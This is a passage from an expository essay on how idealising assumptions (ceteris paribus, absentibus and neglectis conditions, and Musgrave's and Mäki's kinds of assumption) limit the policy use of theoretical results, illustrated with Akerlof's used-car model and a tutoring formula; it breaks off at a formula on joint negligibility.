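# Ceteris paribus, absentibus and neglectis: how idealising assumptions limit the policy relevance of theoretical results

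## What models leave out, and what it means for a result to guide policy

A theoretical result is a conclusion derived from stated assumptions, usually with mathematics, rather than from observations. Such results are common in economics, physics and evolutionary biology. The assumptions nearly always simplify, for example by describing traders who never miscalculate, surfaces without friction, or countries that neither import nor export. Researchers know these assumptions are false but use them because the full situation is too complicated to reason about. They or their readers then often draw conclusions about what a government or a firm ought to do. Whether those conclusions follow depends partly on logic and partly on what the person deciding needs to know.

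### Models, targets and derived results

A model is a simplified system that people study in place of another one, which philosophers call its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car that engineers put in a wind tunnel to learn about the air resistance of a real car. Many models are not physical objects. The Lotka–Volterra model in ecology, for example, consists of equations for imaginary populations of predators and their prey. In either case, researchers first find out what is true of the model and then have to translate that into a claim about the target.

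A well-known model from economics shows how far apart the two stages can be. In 1970 George Akerlof set out to explain why almost-new cars sell for so much less than new ones. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000), an economist who builds such models himself and wonders what can be learned from them, goes through Akerlof's model step by step. Cars in the model differ only in quality, which Akerlof measures in money and distributes evenly from zero to some maximum. Owners value a car at its quality and potential buyers value it at one and a half times that, so a sale at a price in between would benefit both. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale.

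Suppose the going price is *p*. Only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, so the cars on offer range in quality from zero to *p* and average *p*/2. Buyers value such a car at 3/2 × *p*/2, or 3*p*/4. That is less than *p*, so they won't buy. The same reasoning applies at every price, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof's derivation is valid, and no survey of car dealers could refute it, but it establishes only that no trade takes place if the traders, the cars and the information are as he describes them. Economists sometimes include a few of the conditions in the statement of a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) gives a version of the law of demand in which an increase in demand for a good raises its price under perfect competition, provided that the quantity supplied stays constant. More often, economists leave the conditions in the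 model's set-up and state the conclusion without them. If an assumption is false, the proof no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still hold for some other reason.

In Akerlof's model, for example, changing one number makes the market shrink rather than disappear. If quality runs from $1,000 to $5,000, so that even the worst car has some value, and everything else stays the same, the cars on offer at a price *p* between those limits have an average quality of (1,000 + *p*)/2. Buyers value them at three quarters of (1,000 + *p*), which is at least *p* for any price up to $3,000. Buyers with enough money will bid the price up to $3,000, so owners of the worse half of the cars will sell and owners of the better half will keep theirs.

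This is closer to what Akerlof wanted to explain. Sugden remarks that the no-trade result is too strong if taken literally, since people do sell used cars. He takes Akerlof to be describing a tendency in extreme form. A tendency is the contribution a cause makes to an outcome, which other causes may mask or outweigh. Sugden himself thinks that such a model describes an invented world, and that we can draw conclusions about the real world from it only by inductive inference, which can make them credible but cannot prove them.

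### Abstraction and idealisation

A road map that omits the trees along the road contains no falsehood about trees. A map that draws a winding road as a straight line does contain a falsehood about the road. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, uses the word abstraction for leaving things out while still giving a literally true description, and idealisation for treating things as having features they clearly lack, in order to simplify. The same map can do both, for different features. Every description is abstract to some degree, because nobody can mention everything. Idealisation is optional, at least in principle. (Usage varies. Some philosophers, Nancy Cartwright among them, also count it as abstraction when a model falsely neglects a cause.)

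The distinction between omission and idealisation is harder to maintain once somebody starts to calculate. A driver who reads a distance of 30 km off a map and plans to drive at 60 km an hour will expect to arrive in half an hour. The map merely omits traffic lights, but the driver's calculation is correct only if they cause no delay. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about friction. Someone who leaves it out of an equation usually has to imagine it absent, even while describing the step as a mere omission. Since theoretical results come from calculations, much of what modellers describe as leaving a factor out is idealisation, whether they hold the factor constant, assume it away or treat it as too small to matter.

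Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, explains why it is not enough to object that a model's assumptions are false. Idealisations are deliberate falsehoods that are meant to serve some purpose, so a critic has to ask whether they serve it. They are not errors, because the modeller knows they are false, and they are not lies, because the modeller isn't trying to deceive anyone. Nor are they hypotheses awaiting a test. The straightened road is good enough for a driver who wants to know which town comes next, but it could be a serious mistake for one with fuel for 35 km. Godfrey-Smith likewise says that whether an idealisation is good depends on what people want from it, so a description far from the truth can be a good idealisation and one close to the truth can be a bad one.

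### Policy relevance

A result has policy relevance when it gives a reason for choosing one available action over another, so its relevance depends on the available actions as much as on the result. For example, a ministry might be able either to require an independent inspection of every used car before sale or to leave the market alone. Akerlof's result bears on this choice because an inspection would remove the difference in knowledge that keeps good cars off the market. Akerlof also mentions a popular rival explanation of the same low prices, that people simply enjoy owning a new car. If that were the whole story, inspections would cost money and change very little, which would be a reason to leave the market alone.

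The ministry would still need facts missing from the derivation. Akerlof points out that guarantees and brand names can make up for what buyers do not know. Sugden observes that Akerlof gives no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know much more than buyers do, and no argument that the used-car market lacks such remedies already. Compulsory inspection adds little where dealers' guarantees already protect buyers.

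Rol (2008), in *Idealization, abstraction, and the policy relevance of economic theories*, argues that under certain conditions abstraction makes a theory more useful for policy, because an abstract theory fits the actual social world more easily than a concrete one. In Akerlof's paper, for example, the market has exactly four kinds of car. No real market is like that, but in many markets one side knows more than the other, and Akerlof goes on to discuss insurance and rural credit as examples. The abstract version applies to more cases but leaves out detail that some decisions depend on.

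### Direction, size, ranking and warning

A decision-maker may want to know in which direction an action will change an outcome, or by how much. They may also need to rank several options. Sometimes they only need to know that a certain outcome is possible. A false assumption that makes a result useless for one of these purposes can be harmless for another.

Suppose the ministry first wants to know the direction of the effect, whether inspections would increase the number of cars sold. In Akerlof's version sales rise from none to all. In the version with cars worth $1,000 to $5,000 they rise from half to all. The assumption that the worst car is worthless greatly exaggerates the effect but doesn't change its direction. The assumption that inspections are free is more dangerous. A sale creates a gain of half the car's quality, so a car will sell only if that gain exceeds the fee. With a fee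 of $600, every car worth more than $1,200 still sells, which is 95 per cent of them. With a fee of $2,000, only the quarter worth more than $4,000 sell, whereas half would have sold without inspections. Inspections reduce sales once the fee passes $1,500. So a result about direction can still be right when the model greatly exaggerates the effect, but not when the model omits a side effect strong enough to outweigh the effect it includes.

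A change of size can greatly affect a model's results. Engineers who measure the water resistance of a 1:100 model ship cannot multiply the figure by a hundred to get the resistance of the real one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two quantities stand in a complicated nonlinear relation that takes a thorough study to work out. Other idealisations can have little effect. Galileo's law of falling bodies assumes a vacuum. Using a comparison from Milton Friedman, the economist who defended unrealistic assumptions in general, Mäki points out that the law is accurate enough for many purposes when applied to a cannon ball in ordinary air, but fails for a feather.

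Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, quote a definition by the philosophers Elgin and Sober, who count an idealisation as harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value of the effect. How small that difference must be depends on the decision. Ignoring a $600 inspection fee changes the predicted rise in sales from 45 percentage points to 50. A ministry that would go ahead for any rise above 20 points can ignore the fee. If it needed a rise of 48 points, ignoring the fee would lead it to go ahead when the corrected prediction was too low.

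A model can rank options correctly even when all its numbers are wrong. Suppose a straight valley road is 40 km long and a winding mountain road between the same towns is 45 km. A driver using a map that understates both distances by a quarter sees 30 km and just under 34 km, and still picks the shorter route. Now suppose the map instead straightens the bends, so that the mountain road appears to be 30 km and the valley road 40 km. The driver picks the wrong road, even though the valley figure is correct. A ranking stays correct if the distortion affects the options alike or is smaller than the gap between them. A model that treats one policy realistically and idealises its rival can therefore mislead more than one that treats both crudely.

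A model needs the least realism when it is used only to warn that something could happen. The economist Thomas Schelling laid dimes and pennies on a board of 64 squares, leaving some empty, to represent two groups of residents. In one version, a coin stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Even this mild preference produces sharply segregated blocks. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and found the same. The model leaves out house prices, moving costs and any planning authority, so it cannot establish why any actual city is segregated, let alone how much a new housing policy would change this.

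Schelling's model can still inform policy, as Mäki points out. Someone who sees a segregated city may conclude that its residents want to live that way and that the authorities should not intervene. Schelling's result undercuts that inference, because the pattern could also be an unintended outcome that hardly anyone wanted, in which case there may be grounds for intervening. This point holds even though the model leaves out house prices, but it would not hold in a city where an office assigns homes, because the mechanism depends on people choosing where to move. Showing that an outcome is possible can justify an investigation or a cheap precaution, but an expensive programme requires some idea of how likely the outcome is, which a proof of possibility does not provide.

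People seldom say which of these uses they have in mind, and a result that began as a warning can later be used as an estimate in a policy debate. Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, uses the term "chameleon" for models in finance and economics that rest on assumptions with dubious links to the real world, but whose conclusions people apply to the economy without enough criticism. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, also raise the general problem for physics, asking what entitles anyone to draw inferences about real systems from models that everyone knows are distorted. Decision-makers face a practical version of this problem when they have to judge whether a result derived by setting other factors aside can guide action in a world where those factors are present.

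## Other factors held equal, absent or neglected

Economists usually set other factors aside with the phrase *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". They and the philosophers who study their work have used the phrase for several different conditions, and a result that holds under one condition can fail under another.

### From Petty to Marshall's pound

Cicero used the phrase "ceteris paribus" in a non-technical way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its use in economic writing back to Petrus Olivi in 1295. William Petty, probably the first to use it in an English-language publication, applied it in 1662 to a theory that labour determines prices. Petty argued that if a man can bring an ounce of silver from Peru to London in the time he needs to produce a bushel of corn, one is the natural price of the other. If new mines then let him get two ounces as easily as he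 once got one, corn at ten shillings a bushel will be as cheap as it was at five, "caeteris paribus". Petty needed the clause because other changes, such as a bad harvest, could also raise the price of corn.

Alfred Marshall made the clause popular in *Principles of Economics* (1890). He studied the market for one good at a time and temporarily put the inconvenient causes in "a pound called Caeteris Paribus" (a pound was an enclosure for stray animals). He meant to combine his partial solutions into a fuller one later. It is less clear what he thought happened to the causes in the pound. He wrote that economists reduce the other forces to inaction, then immediately added that they only ignore these forces for a while and do not suppose them inert.

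In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins called it an elementary platitude that a prediction need not come true if other things change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ceteris Paribus Laws*, Robbins also mentioned a statesman who had said "Ceteris paribus be damned!" and who had a large following among the critics of economics. The statesman's impatience is understandable, since policymakers have to act while the factors Marshall set aside are free to change.

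Later authors gave separate names to conditions that Marshall had grouped together under *ceteris paribus*. In 1980 the philosopher Geoffrey Joseph wrote of "ceteris absentibus" clauses, under which the other factors are absent rather than equal. Boumans (1999), in *Representation and stability in testing and measuring rational expectations*, distinguished three conditions: the other factors may be constant (*ceteris paribus*), absent (*ceteris absentibus*), or present but small enough to ignore (*ceteris neglectis*). Boumans and Morgan (2001), in *Ceteris paribus conditions*, used the same division in discussing how economists apply their theories. Some people write "ceteris neglectibus" by analogy with the other two terms, but the Latin participle *neglectus* gives *neglectis*.

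### Three conditions in one formula

Suppose a school is deciding whether to give its pupils another hour of tutoring a week. Let X be a pupil's weekly hours of tutoring, Z the weekly hours of help at home, and Y the points the pupil gains on a test over the term. Suppose also that

Y = X(2 − Z) + Z.

Help at home is useful to a pupil without a tutor, which is why Z appears at the end. But it also makes tutoring less useful. One more hour of tutoring changes Y by 2 − Z, and when Z is above 2, the extra hour only tires the pupil out.

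| Condition | Hours of help at home | Effect of one more hour of tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | +2 |
| Held constant | 1 | +1 |
| Held constant | 3 | −1 |
| Neglected | really 0.1, treated as 0 | +2 predicted, +1.9 in fact |

The result for absent help is a conditional claim that an hour of tutoring adds two points if pupils get no help at all. It can be true even in a town where every parent helps. To test it, researchers would have to find pupils who get no help or create that situation, perhaps at a boarding school. A school that wants to rely on the figure must also assume that its own pupils get no help, and a questionnaire to parents could refute that assumption.

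Holding home help constant requires only that it does not change while tutoring increases, which the school can check by asking parents before and after. But whether tutoring does good or harm depends on the level at which home help is held constant. "Tutoring raises scores, other things being equal" is true with one hour of home help and false with three, although other things are equal in both cases.

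Neglecting home help involves claiming that the actual pupils get some help, but too little to matter. The philosopher Alan Musgrave calls this a negligibility assumption. How much is too little depends on the decision, as with the inspection fee for used cars. Ignoring the difference between a gain of 2 points and one of 1.9 would mislead a school that needs 1.95, but not one that needs 1.5.

Hausman (2023), in *Inexactness in Economic Theory*, considers whether economists' generalisations are inexact because they are probabilistic, approximate or qualified by a ceteris paribus clause. Neglecting six minutes of help at home gives an approximate result, which is slightly wrong for every pupil. A result that is right for most pupils but badly wrong for the rest is probabilistically inexact, even though its average error can still be small.

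Evidence that a factor is negligible can also be misleading. Suppose every pupil gets exactly one hour of tutoring. The formula then gives Y = 2 whatever Z is. A researcher who compares pupils with much and little help at home will find no difference in their scores, and may conclude that home help doesn't matter. But with a second hour of tutoring Y becomes 4 − Z, so pupils without help gain four points and those with three hours of help gain only one. The researcher needs to compare how much *tutoring* helps pupils in different homes.

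A factor can be negligible because it is scarce or because it is weak. In the formula, home help can be neglected only because families give just six minutes of it. Had the formula been X(2 − 0.01Z) + Z, even three hours would lower the effect of tutoring only to 1.97. A school where every family gives six minutes of help cannot tell from its own records which case applies, but the difference matters a great deal if parents might start doing more. Boumans (2016), in *Methodological ignorance*, raises a similar problem for experiments. A causal account based only on influences that researchers have directly observed leaves out potential influences, which researchers need to know about to judge whether a result is correct for the experiment itself and whether it carries over to other settings.

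### Comparative and exclusive laws

Philosophers have mostly discussed these conditions as parts of laws, meaning generalisations that support explanations and predictions. In *Ceteris paribus laws*, Schurz (2002) distinguishes comparative laws, which require the other factors to stay the same, from exclusive laws, which require certain factors to be absent or kept within limits where they cannot disturb the result.

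A comparative law states that an increase in X leads to an increase (or a decrease) in Y, provided all other X-independent variables keep their values. Schurz calls a variable X-independent if X does not causally influence it, though the variable may influence X.

The restriction to X-independent variables matters for policy. Suppose parents take more interest once the school offers more tutoring, so that when tutoring goes from one hour to two, help at home goes from one hour to three. The pupil's gain then falls from 2 points to 1, whereas it would have risen from 2 to 3 if home help had stayed at one hour. Because home help depends on tutoring here, it is not X-independent, so a comparative law about tutoring does not hold it constant and must imply that the gain falls. An economist who holds it constant anyway is asking what tutoring does at a fixed level of home help, but the school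 is asking what will happen if it adds the hour.

In the opposite case, home help influences who gets tutoring. Say the school gives an hour of tutoring to pupils who have no help at home and none to pupils who have three hours of home help. The tutored pupils gain 2 points and the others 3, which makes tutoring look harmful, although it added 2 points for everyone who received it. Randomised experiments solve this problem by splitting the pupils into two groups by chance and tutoring only one. Apart from random error, both groups then have the same mix of home help, even if the researchers never thought of it as a factor.

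A randomised trial measures the average effect for the pupils in it. If half of them have no help at home and half have three hours, an extra hour of tutoring raises scores by 0.5 points on average, even though it lowers the scores of those with three hours. In a school where only a fifth have no help and the rest have three hours, the same trial would show an average loss of 0.4 points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a successful trial strongly confirms a comparative law only for the population from which the sample came. Randomisation also does not remove side effects of the treatment. For example, a new teaching method can beat the old one merely because its novelty has motivated the teachers.

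Exclusive laws require other factors to be absent or negligible, not just constant. The law that planets move in elliptical orbits, for instance, assumes that no significant force acts on a planet except the sun's. Many laws have both comparative and exclusive conditions. An increase in demand raises prices only if supply remains constant (a comparative condition) and no regulation stops prices from rising (an exclusive one).

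A comparative law needs no exclusive condition if it holds at every value of the other variables. Schurz proved that this happens only if the causes do not interact, in a technical sense that he defines. If the school's formula were Y = 2X + Z, an hour of tutoring would add two points to every pupil's gain, however much help the pupil had at home. The actual formula contains the product of X and Z, so the effect of one depends on the other, and the claim that tutoring raises scores holds only while Z is below 2. Classical mechanics offers a rare unrestricted case, in which increasing one of the forces on a body increases its acceleration in the direction of that force, whatever the body's mass and whatever other forces act on it. In systems of even moderate complexity, causes usually interact, so most comparative laws need an exclusive condition as well.

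Schurz (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws*, restates the contrast in terms of logic. A law that holds with all others *equal* must be true at every value of the remaining variables, whereas a generalisation that holds with all others *right* ("ceteris rectis") need only be true at some values. The second kind of claim can be very weak. In the formula, it is true that tutoring raises scores when other things are right (for instance, with no help at home), and equally true that it lowers them when other things are right (for instance, with three hours of help). A school that knew only these two facts would have no basis for deciding whether to hire tutors.

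### False or trivial

A restriction does no harm to a law if it is stated explicitly. "Tutoring raises scores for pupils with less than two hours of help at home" includes its restriction, so the law as formulated has no exceptions. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) call a ceteris paribus law "lazy" when the clause merely stands in for conditions that the speaker could have listed.

Often nobody can complete the list of other factors. In 1961 the philosophers Canfield and Lehrer considered the law that a thread breaks when it carries a weight greater than its tensile strength. The thread won't break if a magnet counteracts the weight. One can exclude magnets, but then something else could hold the weight up, and they argued that such exclusions never end. The same is true of the statement that birds can fly, since there is no limit to what can prevent a bird from flying.

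This leads to a dilemma that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos* (Lange 1993), which in turn attributes it to Carl Hempel. If "tutoring raises scores" means that it always does, a single pupil with three hours of help at home makes it false. If it means that tutoring raises scores unless something interferes, and anything that stops scores from rising counts as interference, then no result could contradict it. The law is then true only because of how its defenders use the word "interferes". Lange compares this to someone who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile but explains each failure with a new exception, such as this track or sunny Tuesdays in March, until it is clear that the runner has not claimed anything.

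The dilemma applies only to exclusive clauses that are open-ended. Schurz holds that every other kind of ceteris paribus law has testable content, and that the open-ended kind is "almost vacuous". Earman and colleagues go further. They reject the widely held view that sciences such as economics and psychology may legitimately posit ceteris paribus laws, and deny that such laws exist. Their opponents reply that such laws may be the only ones anyone can hope to find, since interesting generalisations without a ceteris paribus clause are nearly always false.

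A vague clause causes trouble for policy, whatever one thinks should count as a law. Rol points out that if it is unclear what a clause refers to, nobody can judge whether the model holds outside its own assumptions. In a later paper, *On ceteris paribus laws in economics (and elsewhere)* (2012), he adds that economists mean such clauses to exclude disturbing factors, but that those who specify them badly tend to include those factors instead. A school told that tutoring works "other things being equal" cannot tell whether home help is one of those things.

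### Replies to the dilemma and what they let a policymaker check

Several philosophers have tried to save open-ended laws by supplying the missing conditions. Jerry Fodor thought that a law of psychology could have exceptions that psychologists cannot describe, but that scientists in a more basic field such as neurology could in principle state the conditions that complete it. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compared the ceteris paribus clause to a cheque, because whoever asserts the law promises that every failure can be explained by some factor for which there is independent evidence. The runner in Lange's example could not keep this promise merely by naming a new exception after each race.

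The promise is too easy to keep. John Earman and John Roberts considered the supposed law that all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A wooden ball doesn't, but its molecular structure explains why, and there is plenty of independent evidence for that structure, so the absurd law passes the test. Schurz showed that on such accounts it is even a law that a person who looks to the right will see a kangaroo. The test requires only that every outcome have some identifiable cause. This is of little use to a policymaker, because the explanation has to be given only after the policy has failed. If somebody names the completing condition, however, the school can check it by counting how many of its pupils have less than two hours of help at home.

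James Woodward drops the requirement that useful generalisations be laws without exceptions. He requires invariance instead, which means that a relation continues to hold when somebody intervenes to change one of its variables. Invariance comes in degrees, and a relation can be invariant even if it has exceptions or holds only over a limited stretch of space and time (Woodward 2000). In *There Is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law*, Woodward also argues that causal claims do not need a ceteris paribus clause at all. *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* examines this argument.

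This is useful to the school, which can raise tutoring from one hour to two in a few classes and see whether scores rise as predicted. But Woodward's minimum requirement concerns only the variables named in the generalisation. If all the pupils get one hour of help at home, "each hour of tutoring adds one point" passes every such test but fails when home help rises to three hours. The school therefore has to know the range of home help, as well as of tutoring, over which somebody has tried the intervention.

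Lange's answer is that scientists know from their training which disturbing factors the clause covers. These include factors that arise often enough, and cause large enough deviations, to matter for their field's purposes. Economists needn't mention a comet that destroyed all life, for example, though it would upset the law of supply. But a field's purposes may differ from a policymaker's. In Lange's example from ecology, the number of species of a given group, such as birds, that an island supports increases regularly with its area. The rule can fail badly on an island filled with crowded chicken farms. Such farms are common, and ecologists leave them out because their law is not about farming, but a planning authority on a farmed island could hardly ignore them.

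Another reply, which goes back to John Stuart Mill and which Nancy Cartwright developed, treats the law as a statement about a disposition or tendency. On this view tutoring tends to add two points an hour even for a pupil with three hours of home help whose score it lowers, so this pupil is not an exception to the law. But the school cannot predict the pupil's score without a rule for combining the tendencies of tutoring and home help. Physicists have such a rule for forces, which they add together. In the school's case the rule is the formula itself, and if nobody knows the formula, the school cannot tell from the tendency whether scores will rise or fall. The dilemma can also return when someone has to state the circumstances in which the disposition would show itself fully.

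Finally, some philosophers read "ceteris paribus" as "normally". Wolfgang Spohn takes normal conditions to be those that mostly hold in the small region of space and time that people inhabit. Under Hooke's law, for example, the force on a spring is proportional to how far it stretches. The law needs many qualifications, but it works for well-made springs handled with ordinary care, and shops long relied on it in their scales. Schurz argues that in biology and the social sciences a law of this kind implies that most cases fit it. *Economic Models and Ceteris Normalibus Laws* (2018) uses the label "ceteris normalibus" in economics, but partly in a different sense, for laws about what a factor has the power to produce.

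If a normality claim does imply that most cases fit, a policymaker can test it by counting. The school could find out for what share of comparable pupils tutoring has raised scores. A high share would justify expecting the same for the next pupil, as long as the school knew nothing unusual about that pupil's circumstances. Unlike a mathematical proof, this expectation is open to revision. Someone who knows that birds normally fly will expect a particular bird to fly until they learn that its wing is broken. Similarly, the school should drop its prediction for a pupil who turns out to have three hours of help at home, even if tutoring has worked for nine pupils out of ten.

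## Musgrave's three kinds of assumption and their revisions

A model's assumptions will usually be false of the situation where someone wants to use it, whether the model holds other factors constant, removes them or neglects them. Whether that is a good objection depends on what the modeller meant to claim by making the assumption. Economists have argued about this since 1953, when Milton Friedman published a defence of unrealistic assumptions. Many economists found it liberating, though most specialists in economic method thought it was flawed.

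### Friedman's essay and the F-twist

Friedman wrote "The Methodology of Positive Economics" partly in reply to critics of the standard theory of the firm, which assumes that businesses maximise their expected returns. The critics objected that business people do not, and perhaps cannot, behave like this. Friedman answered that economists should judge a theory by comparing its predictions with experience and with the predictions of its rivals, and should not reject it because its assumptions are unrealistic.

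Part of Friedman's argument was that every theory is unrealistic. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the traders' eye colour and family size and the chemistry of the soil, and it would be useless. He also argued that nobody can tell by inspection which omissions matter. Business people differ in their costs and in their eye colour, and we have to see how much each factor improves the predictions to learn that costs matter more. As Caamaño Alegre (2020) explains in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, Friedman therefore saw no need to test assumptions separately from their theory.

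Friedman went further in his most quoted sentence, writing that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". The economist Paul Samuelson named this position the "F-twist" in 1963. According to Nurmi's *The F-Twist and the Evaluation of Political Institutions*, critics were struck by the inverse relation between significance and realism, which makes an apparent defect look like a merit.

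In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki separates the claim that a lack of realism doesn't matter from the stronger claim that it is a virtue. If it were a virtue, physicists could improve on Galileo's law of falling bodies by assuming infinite air pressure instead of a vacuum, and economists could improve the theory of the firm by assuming that businesses maximise their losses. Even the weaker claim fails for used cars, because a theory that assumed buyers and sellers had the same information would miss Akerlof's mechanism.

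Friedman has a reputation as an instrumentalist, someone who treats theories as tools for prediction and does not ask whether they are true. Mäki finds Friedman's essay too inconsistent for any such label and calls it an "F-Mix". In some passages Friedman asks whether assumptions are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", which is a question about how close they are to the truth. He also says that a theory typically includes the claim that certain forces are important and others are not, and such a claim can be true even if the theory describes a simplified world. Other passages fit his reputation better, such as his suggestion that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one deliberately sought the most sunlight. Mäki sets this passage aside, admits that he is partly rewriting the essay, and makes no claim about what Friedman intended.

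Even on this sympathetic reading, Friedman's essay contains two confusions. First, it uses omission to excuse idealisation. Every theory has to leave out things like eye colour, but that does not justify wrongly describing traders as maximisers. Second, it compares the assumption that firms maximise returns with Galileo's assumption of a vacuum. Mäki replies that the vacuum removes a disturbance so that physicists can study gravity alone, while maximisation is the economist's counterpart of gravity itself. The counterpart of the vacuum would be the assumption that business people have no *other* motives. That assumption could be false even if business people do try to maximise returns, just as gravity still pulls on a feather that drifts in the wind.

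Friedman's phrase "as if" adds to the difficulty because economists use it for different purposes, as *Three kinds of 'as-if' claims* (Lehtinen 2013) illustrates. An economist who says that people behave as if they optimise may know that they don't, but think the error makes no difference to the model's results. An economist who says that people behave as if only self-interest moved them may think this describes their behaviour accurately enough, because their other motives are weak. Someone who says that voters act as if they had calculated probabilities may describe how they vote quite accurately, but credit them with calculations they never make. Musgrave complained in 1981 that the logic of such statements was "terribly unclear". He asked instead what an economist is claiming when making an assumption.

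### Three claims in one sentence

Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, traced the F-twist to Friedman's failure to distinguish three types of assumption. One of his examples is "assume that the budget is balanced", where the budget is the government's. Musgrave calls this a negligibility assumption if the economist means that whether the budget is balanced makes no detectable difference to the matter under study. It is a domain assumption if the economist means that the results that follow hold *if* the budget is balanced. It is a heuristic assumption if the economist is asking readers to suppose that the budget is balanced until a later step, in order to simplify the reasoning.

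A critic who replies that governments rarely balance their budgets is making a different argument against each of these. Suppose the economist's model predicts how a rise in interest rates will affect unemployment, and the economist can compare its predictions with what happened in forty countries, four of which have balanced budgets.

If the assumption is a negligibility claim, the critic's remark is no objection, because the economist already accepts that 36 of the countries have unbalanced budgets and predicts that the model will work there anyway. The critic has to show that the model doesn't work there. Nurmi reports that Musgrave gives Friedman credit here, since a negligibility assumption can be tested only by testing the whole theory that contains it. If the model passes, the claim that budgets make no difference was true, so the theory succeeded with the help of a realistic assumption.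 The F-twist is mistaken here because it is based only on the literal sentence about a balanced budget.

If the balanced budget is a domain assumption, it is a serious criticism to say that balanced budgets are rare. The theory then applies to only four of the forty countries, though this doesn't show that it is false. Musgrave concluded that the more unrealistic a theory's domain assumptions are, the less testable and therefore the less significant the theory is, which is the reverse of Friedman's dictum.

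If the assumption is heuristic, none of the 40 countries can count against the theory yet, because the economist has not finished it. Musgrave's example is Newton's explanation of the solar system. Newton first ignored the planets' gravitational pull on each other because he thought it was too small to matter. When astronomers' observations became more precise, the assumption became a temporary simplification, which he removed by working out how the planets disturb each other's orbits. A critic of a heuristic assumption can ask when the economist will remove it and whether doing so improves the predictions.

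Musgrave held that the F-twist is also false of heuristic assumptions, but Nurmi objects that he merely asserts this. Nurmi finds some support for Friedman in the statement that firms behave as if they maximise returns. It could be treated as a heuristic assumption, and it is unrealistic but helps account for a wide range of behaviour. He adds that such a case neither establishes nor refutes the F-twist. Newton's case favours Musgrave, because the theory became more accurate when its assumptions became more realistic.

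### How a refuted claim can survive

Musgrave also conjectured that criticism can turn a negligibility assumption into a domain assumption, and then into a heuristic one. The change is easy to miss because the economist can still state the assumption in the same words.

Suppose the model's predictions are wrong in 20 of the 36 countries with unbalanced budgets, and the economist replies that the theory was only ever about countries that balance their budgets. Failures in any of the 36 then no longer count against the theory, so only four of the original 40 countries can refute it. If the predictions also fail in two of those four, the economist can say that the balanced-budget model was a first approximation. After that, no country can refute the theory until somebody supplies the next version.

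Either retreat can be reasonable. Restricting a theory to the cases where it works is a normal response to evidence, and Newton's simplification was harmless because he later removed it. Musgrave worried about retreats that nobody notices. Nurmi describes how such a retreat can happen in political theory, where some researchers explain political behaviour by assuming that people act rationally. They may first claim that departures from rationality are negligible. When this claim causes problems, they can easily avoid them by saying that the theory covers only disinterested actors and excludes altruistic or ritual behaviour.

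In a passage that the World Economics Association reprints in *Keen – Friedman and assumptions in economics*, the economist Steve Keen says that the assumptions of advanced theory are often even more unrealistic than those of introductory courses. Economists often tell sceptical students that advanced courses drop the unrealistic assumptions. If Keen is right, those assumptions were never heuristic in Musgrave's sense, because no later step removes them.

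The retreat matters to a finance minister whose country has a large deficit. As long as the budget's effect is assumed to be negligible, the model gives a forecast for that country. If the assumption becomes a domain assumption, the model gives no forecast for that country, and if it becomes a heuristic one, the minister has to wait for a later model. Either revision removes the support for advice based on the original forecast, even if the model's equations are unchanged.

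### Mäki's revisions

In Musgrave's version of the negligibility claim, a factor makes no *detectable* difference. Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, distinguishes detectability from negligibility. An effect is detectable if researchers can measure it, whether or not it matters for their purpose. If foreign trade changes a country's inflation rate by 0.3 percentage points, statisticians may well detect the difference, but a central bank that only needs its forecast to be within half a point can neglect it.

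An effect can also be undetectable without being negligible. Suppose a vaccine kills one in 100,000 of the people who receive it. A trial with a thousand participants would almost certainly record no deaths from the vaccine, but a health ministry that vaccinated 60 million people could expect to cause about 600. The ministry would therefore be wrong to treat the effect as negligible because the trial had correctly reported detecting none.

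Even for a fixed purpose, a negligibility claim can be true in one place and false in another. Mäki's *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* discusses the common assumption that an economy is closed, meaning it has no exports or imports. Hardly any economy is closed, but an economist may use the assumption to claim that foreign trade has a negligible effect on inflation. For a forecast of a given accuracy, this claim is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, because the American economy depends less on trade.

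Mäki also splits Musgrave's domain assumptions, separating out what he later calls applicability assumptions. These are claims about a model, for example that it applies only to economies in which foreign trade is absent or negligible. Such a claim can be true even if no economy of that kind exists. Anyone who wants to use the model must also establish that their own economy is of that kind. A Finnish official who accepts the claim about the model but never checks whether Finland fits it could get a bad forecast even if the modeller made no mistake. According to Mäki, economists seldom state such assumptions explicitly or test them systematically, and rely mostly on judgement.

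Mäki renames heuristic assumptions "early-step" assumptions, and he thinks that Musgrave's answer to Friedman fails for them. An economist who says that the economy is closed may be claiming that trade is negligible, and if that claim is true, it doesn't matter that the original sentence is false. But if the economist means only that a later chapter of the textbook will add foreign trade, that can be true without giving anyone a reason to think that the closed-economy result holds in Finland. If nobody has written the later chapter yet, it may be only a promise. Mäki makes the same point about assumptions that economists adopt because they are useful in teaching, make models elegant or help to get a paper into a journal.

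His paper of 2000 also introduces the joint negligibility assumption. Modellers usually neglect many factors at once, and the claim that each is negligible does not imply that all of them together are. The tutoring formula can be extended to show this. Suppose that twenty factors, of which help at home is only one, reduce the benefit of tutoring, so that one more hour raises a pupil's score by

2 − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z₂₀).

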